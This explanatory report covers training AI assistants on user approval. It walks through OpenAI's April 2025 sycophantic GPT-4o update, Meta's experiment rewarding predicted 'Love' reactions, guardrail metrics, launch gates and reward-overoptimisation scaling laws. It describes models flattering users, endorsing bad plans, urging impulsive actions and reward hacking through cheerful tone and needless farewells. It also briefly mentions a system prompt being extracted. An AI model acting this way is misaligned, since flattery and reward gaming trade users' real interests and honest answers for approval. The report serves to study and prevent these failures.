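# Guardrail metrics, held-out audits and launch gates for AI models trained on user satisfaction

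## What does it mean to train on user approval, and where can it be checked?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then train it further to shape how it answers people, which requires judgements about which answers are good. Traditionally, annotators made these judgements using written guidelines. A company with a popular product can also get them from its users, who click thumbs up or down, attach emoji, complain and say thank you. An approval signal is any sign that a user liked a reply when they received it. Training on user approval means adjusting the model so that its replies earn more of these signals.

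But people approve of many things besides help. A model trained hard enough to win approval can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic ChatGPT update that the company released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### From a click to a release

Meta AI users can press and hold on a reply and pick a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turns these reactions into training data. Each example contains up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a "Love" reaction or 0 if it didn't. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, so a 0 nearly always means that the user didn't react, and it is very weak evidence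 of dislike. Meta oversamples the replies labeled 1 until they make up a tenth of a dataset of one million examples.

On this data they train a reward model, a model that learns to predict a rating and whose predictions then serve as the reward in training. Training needs such a stand-in because the assistant will write a great many new replies that no user ever sees. Meta's reward model began as a small language model. The engineers swapped the layer that picks the next word for one that outputs a single number $p$, the estimated probability of a heart, and trained it to minimise

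$$-\left[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the label. The penalty grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. Since hearts are a hundred times commoner in the training set than in the live product, $p$ overstates the true odds, but it can still rank one reply above another.

Most users don't click a feedback button, so companies also infer approval from the chat log. An automatic judge (a classifier or language model that labels conversations in place of a person) uses the user's next message to infer what they thought of the previous reply. "Thanks, that fixed it" counts as approval, and "no, I meant last year's figures" counts as disapproval. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort these follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks, then discards the ambiguous middle level and trains a reward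 model on the other four. Some developers use cruder cues. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's character chatbots, describes predicting whether the user will carry on chatting within ten minutes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that other developers have used the length of the user's replies.

Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI describes the loop simply: show the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Approval is one reward among several. In outline, a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

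$$R(x,y)=w_1R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+w_2R_{\text{safe}}(x,y)+w_3R_{\text{approval}}(x,y)$$

and the engineers choose the weights. The larger $w_3$ is, the more helpfulness the training will trade away for a thumbs-up. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Approval can also get in by a side door. Nie and colleagues keep their predictors of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning and use them to help rank candidate replies. The best of those become examples for the next model to imitate.

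A training run produces candidate models. Staff test these offline, without real users, and put a promising one into an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares outcomes. Nie and colleagues typically give each version a tenth of the traffic and read the result after a week. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the results are good, the company releases the new version to everyone and can use the conversations that follow in the next round of training.

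Approval can enter this process three times. It is a reward in training, it can help choose the candidate for the A/B test, and it is an outcome in that test. Han and colleagues recommend the second use, screening models before release with their heart predictor alongside other checks. A model that has learned to win people's approval should do well at all three stages, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests.

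### What approval captures and what it misses

User approval is useful because it gives a company a good deal of information about where its product fails, including things that only users know. For example, they saw the code crash when they ran it, or they know which of two meanings they intended. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints point to real faults that a model often misses when asked to improve its own answer.

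But few users give feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that users of a coding assistant at Google gave a thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns. Inferring sentiment from users' messages raised the coverage to about 8%, most of it negative. In a survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024), the most common reason for never giving feedback was not knowing that the buttons existed. The feedback that does arrive comes from an unrepresentative sample of people and moments. Han and colleagues report that hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give them as a way of saying goodbye. The data mostly misses people who ask a factual question, such as the date of a tax deadline, and leave once they have the right answer.

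A second weakness is timing. Users rate advice before acting on it and may never come back to revise the rating. Timing also skews ratings within a conversation. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that comes later, so a model that predicts thumbs ratings comes to favour long answers over useful questions. Ratings are also hard to link to what happened afterwards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, stores the whole conversation with each thumbs rating for up to five years but unlinks it from the user's identity before using it. This is a sensible privacy measure, but it makes it hard to find out whether the advice worked.

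A warm tone can also earn a heart reaction whatever the content, and a user may be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong or annoyed by a correct one. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure. Users mark an assistant down for declining a dangerous request even when it was right to decline, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have turned down. More data of the same kind won't help in such cases, because the label is the reverse of what it should be.

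### Two replies to a weak business plan

In an invented example, someone wants to leave a salaried job and spend $60,000 of savings on a service that delivers lunch to offices. The plan is to sell 80 lunches a day at $12 each. Each lunch costs $9 to make and deliver, and rent, wages and insurance come to $7,000 a month. With 21 working days, the margin on the lunches is 80 × 21 × $3 = $5,040 a month, so the business would lose nearly $2,000 a month even if it hit its sales target.

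A cheerful reply praises the founder's courage, suggests three names for the company and sets out a launch checklist. A candid reply is also friendly, but it calculates that the business must sell about 112 lunches a day to break even, and suggests selling a trial week to a few offices before the founder resigns. An early version of the model might instead write a page of boilerplate about market research.

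Suppose that, among users who rate these replies, 75% give a thumbs-up to the cheerful one, 65% to the candid one and 30% to the boilerplate. A reward model trained on the ratings reproduces these figures. They are the proxy score, the measured quantity that training or selection pushes up as a stand-in for the quality the company wants. Separately, a few people who have run small businesses read the plan and the replies without seeing the ratings, and mark each reply out of ten for how well it would serve the founder. They give the candid reply 8, the cheerful one 3 and the boilerplate 2. These marks are the audited quality, which is quality as judged by a careful procedure that played no part in training or selecting the model.

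Reinforcement learning now shifts the mix of replies towards whatever scores best on the proxy.

| Stage of training | Boilerplate | Candid | Cheerful | Proxy score | Audited quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45.0% | 3.9 |
| Middle | 10% | 60% | 30% | 64.5% | 5.9 |
| Late | 0% | 10% | 90% | 74.0% | 3.5 |

At first the proxy score and audited quality both rise, because users and experts dislike boilerplate. After that, the model can gain approval only by replacing candour with cheer, so the proxy score keeps rising while audited quality falls below where it began. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy score so far that it keeps rising while audited quality stalls or falls. The users in the example were not foolish, and nearly two thirds of those who rated the candid reply liked it. A ten-point gap was enough because training exploits any consistent gap if it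 runs for long enough.

Somebody who watches only the proxy column will release the late model. One remedy is a guardrail metric, a measure that need not improve but must not worsen by more than a set margin if a change is to launch. If $g$ is the share of replies that name a fatal flaw when a plan has one, and $\delta$ is the margin, the condition is

$$g_{\text{new}}\geq g_{\text{old}}-\delta$$

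Only the candid reply names the flaw, so $g$ rises from 30% in the starting model to 60% in the middle one, then falls to 10% in the late one. If the starting model is the current release and the margin is two percentage points, the middle model passes and the late one fails.

A company chooses a counter-metric because it should get worse if the proxy score is rising for the wrong reasons. Here testers could submit the same lunch plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and count how often the assistant's verdict changes. That rate will keep rising if the assistant has learned to please the person asking, but it should not rise if the assistant has learned to assess plans better. The measure can also serve as a guardrail once someone sets a margin for it.

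Both kinds of measure can mislead when they are too narrow. For example, an assistant that claimed to find a fatal flaw in every plan would score perfectly on $g$ but would talk people out of good businesses. The test set therefore also needs sound plans, for which encouragement is the accurate answer.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest place to check is the training mix, the examples and reward weights used in a run. Engineers can lower the weight on approval or clean the labels. Peng and colleagues, for instance, have a language model reread the negative labels and correct those where the assistant was right to refuse. Han and colleagues got little from filtering and rely on a separate safety reward to counteract the approval reward. A check at this stage takes little effort and prevents faults before the model learns them, but it only covers faults that someone anticipated.

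Tests before release measure the candidate's behaviour directly. The tests OpenAI lists are question sets on subjects such as mathematics and coding, safety evaluations, and hours of hands-on use by experienced staff. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, such tests across the industry mostly use prompts that are synthetic, written by hand, or picked from real traffic for being difficult. These prompts can show that a model will flatter a founder under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will do so in ordinary use.

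Auditors can replay real conversations by taking recent chats, cutting each one off just before the assistant's reply, having the candidate model write that reply, and grading the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a pre-release test of this kind, built on realistic conversation contexts, as an addition to targeted tests. A replay is most convincing as a held-out audit, an assessment whose prompts, graders and results all stay out of training and model selection. The prompts are the easiest of these to keep separate. Nie and colleagues do so strictly, but one of their offline graders is the reward model that guided training. A candidate that has learned to exploit that model's blind spots will exploit them again in the test.

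The A/B test brings in real users, who can react to what the new model actually wrote. If the company counts only thumbs and time spent, it is measuring the same proxy again with different people. The test becomes a check when it also includes guardrail metrics, such as how often users return to report that an answer was wrong. The length of the test matters too, because a week is enough to collect many heart reactions but far too short for users to find out that a lunch business the model endorsed loses money.

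Only follow-up after release can measure such outcomes. A company can ask consenting users a month later whether the advice turned out to be good, or keep auditing samples of live conversations. By then the model has already advised many people, so these checks limit the damage and inform the next training run.

Someone still has to act on a bad result at any of these points. A launch gate is a rule that a failed check stops or delays a release, enforced by someone with the authority to do so. Without one, the late model in the lunch example could fail its guardrail and still be released because its approval figures were the team's best ever.

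## Why did OpenAI release an over-agreeable ChatGPT in April 2025?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Within days people were posting screenshots of its absurd praise. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. ChatGPT replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (VentureBeat, 2025) recounts a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and worth a $30,000 investment. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

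The company withdrew the update and on 2 May published a post-mortem that describes each stage of its review process. Most of what outsiders know about the checks comes from that document. In November 2025, The New York Times published an account, based partly on unnamed employees, that conflicts with the company's version on one important point.

### What changed in training

OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April candidate included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

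Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, because training responds to the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid reply 5 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward favours the flattering reply by 3 points, and the memory and data changes add the equivalent of 2 points and 1 point in its favour. Each change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. Together they put the flattering reply ahead by 1 point, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards it for the rest of the run.

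Changes to a model can also reinforce one another. For example, a model that remembers what a user hopes to hear can flatter them more effectively. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The company called this an early assessment. To confirm it, engineers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure each version's sycophancy. The post-mortem contains no such experiment, so the thumbs reward is the most likely cause but has not been shown to be responsible. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also suspects the thumbs reward. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards increases the simplest one. Praise is a simple way to earn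 reward because it works on almost any topic, whereas a correct answer requires knowledge of the particular subject.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's use of thumbs data was new. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the data this way before, despite collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents thumbs data as an ordinary part of shaping its models. Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o through paired comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates on their choices. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges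 the answer. Both thumbs and paired comparisons work this way, so removing the new reward would not have removed the pressure to flatter.

Some observers blamed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted two versions, according to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). The earlier one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said publicly that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). The wording evidently mattered, because OpenAI says that editing the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. The company still replaced the whole model the next day. Joanne Jang,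 who led its Model Behavior team, said that system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, VentureBeat reports.

### What each check showed

OpenAI says its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good". None of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (copying the user's manner), but had not made that research part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy check was strange because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users.

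OpenAI could block a launch over its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A founder who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious, and an over-agreeable answer harms the founder. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (made-up claims stated confidently) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress over time, so a poor result would not by itself have stopped the release.

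OpenAI staff try out candidate models by hand in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the post-mortem, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the model was better, because OpenAI had trained it on the same kinds of signal that the test measured.

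The update had good scores, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI considered holding it back on their subjective impressions alone, but released it because of the positive signals from users. The company now calls this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and points out that AI researchers spend their careers learning to trust measurements over gut feeling. With so many measurements, it is easy to assume that they cover everything.

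### What employees told The New York Times

The newspaper reports that staff called the released candidate HH, that users were more likely to return to it each day, and that the Model Behavior team objected to it before launch. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, says that the team warned about sycophantic behaviour and that management overrode the team because engagement took priority.

OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but it does not mention return rates or an objection from a particular team. The accounts differ most over how specific the warning was. OpenAI underrated weak evidence if testers reported only vague unease, but if a team responsible for the model's personality named sycophancy, it released the model despite a specific warning about behaviour its own rules forbade. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed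 sycophancy outside the formal testing sessions, but OpenAI has not published the testers' reports. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what score a model needed to pass.

The two sides also seem to differ on the motive. Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and says that the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about retention at all. The Times reported, according to The Decoder, that daily and weekly return rates became the decisive measures of ChatGPT's success. Both claims can be true, because engineers can build several candidates without thinking about retention. If managers then choose the one that brings the most people back, they favour whatever makes people return, including flattery.

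### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update and did little to announce it. Friday's release notes mention memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but not a new reward from user ratings. As the update went out, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it had improved the model's personality but admitted that the model still "glazes too much" (slang for lavishing praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

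OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the old model back by Tuesday morning, and Altman promised it to paying users later that day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

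Users in the A/B test liked a model that many others mocked. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests and then failed in the shops. Someone choosing between two answers may prefer the one with a compliment in it, but be tired of compliments by the fiftieth message. This explanation fits OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It fits less well with the reported rise in daily returns, since those users had seen the model more than once and still came back.

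Most users may have liked the update. People who post complaints on social media are no more representative than people who click thumbs-up, and VentureBeat reports Jang saying that some users enjoyed the model's outgoing, emoji-filled personality. The screenshots posted in the backlash show the model flattering people, but the complaints are poor evidence of how many users minded. The update would have been faulty even if every user had been delighted, because the Model Spec says that the assistant exists to help people, not to flatter them.

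The rollback did not end the problem. The Times, which called the restored version GG, and The Decoder both described that version as sycophantic too. GG is probably the 27 March update, the last GPT-4o update in OpenAI's release notes before the withdrawn one. OpenAI said that the restored version gave more balanced responses, which may well be true compared with HH. But Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the annoying personality, and the withdrawn update was only one of them.

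### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and let users choose among several default personalities. The post-mortem of 2 May concentrated on the release process. In it, OpenAI undertook to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it;
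- block launches on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and test more widely whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch;
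- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The second promise matters most because it reverses the rule OpenAI applied in April. This promise would let a tester's judgement stop a model that users like. But the post-mortem doesn't specify who can block a release or how much unease is enough to justify it. OpenAI also didn't promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. A later section covers what has happened since.

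### Would any single check have caught it?

The most obvious missing check is a sycophancy test. OpenAI could have used question sets that researchers had already published, including one from Anthropic. OpenAI described the April model as "noticeably more sycophantic" than its predecessor, and a difference that users noticed within a weekend should show up in a reasonable test. But Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such tests would have shown, and he considers the missing test only part of the explanation. The replay audits in OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* can't answer his question for the April model, because they cover GPT-5 models from August 2025 onwards.

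OpenAI would also have needed a rule that a bad sycophancy score blocks a release. In April 2025 it used its deception and hallucination tests mainly to track progress. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, managers would have had one more warning to weigh against positive user feedback, and they had already put that feedback ahead of other warnings.

A longer A/B test looks less promising because, if the reported return rates are right, measuring the same things for more weeks could have strengthened the case for release. The test would have needed a different measure, such as whether users later regretted acting on ChatGPT's advice.

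The expert testers are the only check known to have produced a warning before launch. A rule delaying any release that made them uneasy would have stopped this one, even if OpenAI had not foreseen the particular fault. Such a rule would also delay some sound models. Lambert notes that slightly strange models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about nine of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only a quarter of their warnings would then point to a real fault. That is too few to justify abandoning every model they dislike, but enough to justify a few days' investigation. In April, testers could have spent those days showing the candidate bad plans and comparing its assessments with the previous model's.

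Based on the public record, a vibe check with the power to block a launch would have been the best safeguard against the April update, but it would probably not have caught the version before it. According to the March release notes, early testers found that model better at understanding what they meant, and there is no public sign that anyone tried to stop it. Hands-on testers notice a sudden change more easily than a slow drift, and a guardrail that compares each model only with the last has the same weakness. With a margin of two percentage points, five successive updates could each pass and together raise the rate of flattery by ten points. OpenAI would also have needed a fixed limit to catch that drift, based on what the Model Spec requires rather than on the previous model's behavior.

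## How hard can an approval signal be optimised before quality falls?

Meta has published an experiment that isolates the effect of an approval reward, something OpenAI's post-mortem does not do. Han and colleagues trained three versions of one model that differed only in how much predicted "Love" reactions counted towards the reward, then tested all three on real users.

### Meta's three models

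Each run started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The engineers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 every time, using reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate and 0.3 in the aggressive. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made replies like it more likely. A penalty discouraged drift from the starting model. In the A/B test that followed, each version answered at least a million prompts.

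| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies.

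The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies did not get longer. They also ended replies with about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greets the assistant, which answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressively optimised version says goodbye every time. This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

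The farewells explain little of the aggressive version's 28% gain in heart rate. If a reply with "bye" still earns hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such replies by two percentage points lifts the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to count. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues also found that the heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone or style.

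The reported fall in helpfulness is 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean very little, because a reward model trained on pairs of replies learns only the differences between scores, and its zero point is arbitrary. The differences themselves are more informative. Under the usual formula for such models, a gap of 0.25 implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52% for the moderate version. However, the scores apparently come from the same helpfulness model that guided the training, so they are a second proxy rather than an audit of quality, and the true loss could be larger or smaller.

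Han and colleagues saw reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward to score well without doing what its designers wanted) only in the aggressive version, and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. However, some side effects appeared well before most of the benefit. The moderate version got about a third of the aggressive version's extra hearts, but it already had about 60% of the rise in "bye", all of the rise in safety violations and roughly all of the drop in follow-up questions.

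### Predicted hearts as a release test

Before training on the heart predictor, the Meta team checked it against ten earlier models. For each model, they averaged the predictor's scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in hearts when live users tried that model. The correlation was 0.95, so they advise screening models with the score before release, alongside other checks.

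The correlation does not support using the score as a launch gate for models trained on it. Meta had not optimised any of the ten for hearts, so their scores differed for other reasons, such as one model happening to be warmer than another. A vocabulary test is a good guide to children's reading ability only if they haven't memorised the word list. Similarly, a model trained on the heart predictor can learn to give replies that the predictor wrongly scores highly, and there is no evidence from the ten earlier models of how often this happens.

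The three-way test offers a little evidence. The average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Predictions would be expected to overshoot if the models had exploited the predictor's errors. However, both predictions fall within the 95% confidence intervals of the live results, and the oversampling of hearts in the training data distorts the predictor's scale, so the gap could easily be noise.

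Even a perfect forecast of hearts would be an inadequate release test. The aggressive model scored highest of the three but also added needless goodbyes most often, so a team that looked only at the score would have released it.

### How solid is the 9.7%?

Han and colleagues calculate significance by treating every prompt as an independent trial. With $N$ prompts in each group, and with $\hat p$ the average of the heart rates $\hat p_t$ and $\hat p_c$ in the treatment and control groups, the test statistic is

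$$z=\frac{\hat p_t-\hat p_c}{\sqrt{2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

For the moderate version, with a million prompts in each group, this gives $z\approx2.12$ and $p=0.034$, just inside the conventional limit of 0.05.

But one user sends many prompts, and some users give hearts freely while others never do. A million prompts therefore contain less information than a million independent trials would. If each user sends $m$ prompts and the correlation between two reactions from the same user is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

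$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The moderate result loses significance once this factor passes 1.17. Ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02 already give 1.18. Uneven use raises the factor further. Suppose nine users in ten send 5 prompts and the tenth sends 55. The average is still 10, but the heavy users supply more than half the data. With the same correlation, the factor rises to about 1.6 and $p$ to about 0.10.

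The 28% result is much more robust, because the variance would have to grow about ninefold to overturn it. Meta may also have had well over a million prompts per group, which would strengthen both results. Either way, the problem is easy to fix by computing each user's rate of giving hearts first, or by resampling whole users instead of prompts. Until someone does so, the evidence shows that a weight of 0.3 raises hearts but only suggests that a weight of 0.1 does.

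### The overoptimisation curves

Three weights are too few to show where quality turns down. The classic attempt to trace the whole curve is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a measure of how far training had moved a model, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability for the trained model, then

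$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL is the average, over replies the trained model writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. An unchanged model has a KL of 0. At a KL of 1, a typical reply is about 2.7 times as likely as it was before training. Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of the square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

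The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because measuring true quality at every step would have required a huge number of human ratings. They had the gold model label pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and the small reward model picks one. The gain in gold score then follows

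$$R(d)=d(a-bd)$$

while for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d)=d(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $a$ describes how much early optimisation improves real quality, and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable as replies move away from those it was trained on.

With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives a gain of $d-0.25d^2$, which peaks at 1.0 when $d=2$, then falls to 0.75 at $d=3$ and zero at $d=4$. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in line with $d$ throughout. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL is $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$, so $d=2$ means choosing the best of about 147 replies and $d=3$ the best of about 22,000.

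Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the results when they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$. However, it does not give a safe KL limit for general use. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method is wrong for the other.

A more basic difficulty in applying these curves to approval is that the gold model stands in for whoever supplies the labels. Meta's labels are hearts, so the equivalent curve would show when hearts begin to fall. At a weight of 0.3 hearts were still rising, but the model had become worse in other ways, such as asking fewer questions and saying goodbye too soon. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also diverge from what people really want, and that their experiments leave this out. For approval signals this is likely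 to be the larger problem, and collecting more hearts would not solve it.

### What newer work confirms and revises

The general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, has held up well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact equation.

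The biggest revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more labels help but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and $K$ is the KL that the engineers allow. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more real gain, because the data cannot identify better replies. The logarithm makes progress slow. Doubling the data raises the useful KL by only about 0.7, and multiplying it by 500 raises it by about 6.

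Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. Plain $\log M$ fit almost equally well, at 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ much worse, at 80.3%. The labels were again simulated, and the researchers chose among existing replies instead of training a model to write better ones. The result therefore supports a tighter KL limit when feedback is scarce, but it doesn't provide a formula for calculating that limit from the number of heart reactions.

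A company can also collect new labels on the latest model's replies and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after three and some remained. The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and restarting from the original model each time.

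Larger models may also help. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, even with the better of its reward designs.

### Comparing the remedies

Lowering the weight on approval is the easiest remedy, and the one Meta used. However, the weight only sets how much approval counts relative to other rewards, and doesn't limit how far helpfulness can fall. If heart reactions are easy to gain, the model can lose a good deal of helpfulness even at a low weight. The right weight also depends on how long training lasts, so a value that worked in one run may be too high in a longer one.

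Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual way to limit drift, acted like stopping training early. The model ended up at a smaller KL, but its quality was no better than that of an unpenalised model at the same KL. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty also restrains good changes as well as bad ones, and some bad changes add very little KL. Raising the share of replies that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% can take a KL of as little as 0.017, compared with 0.64 for picking the best of four replies. Meta's runs included a KL penalty, but farewells still became more common.

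Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, a model can earn unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this is more a risk for future rewards than a problem with current ones.

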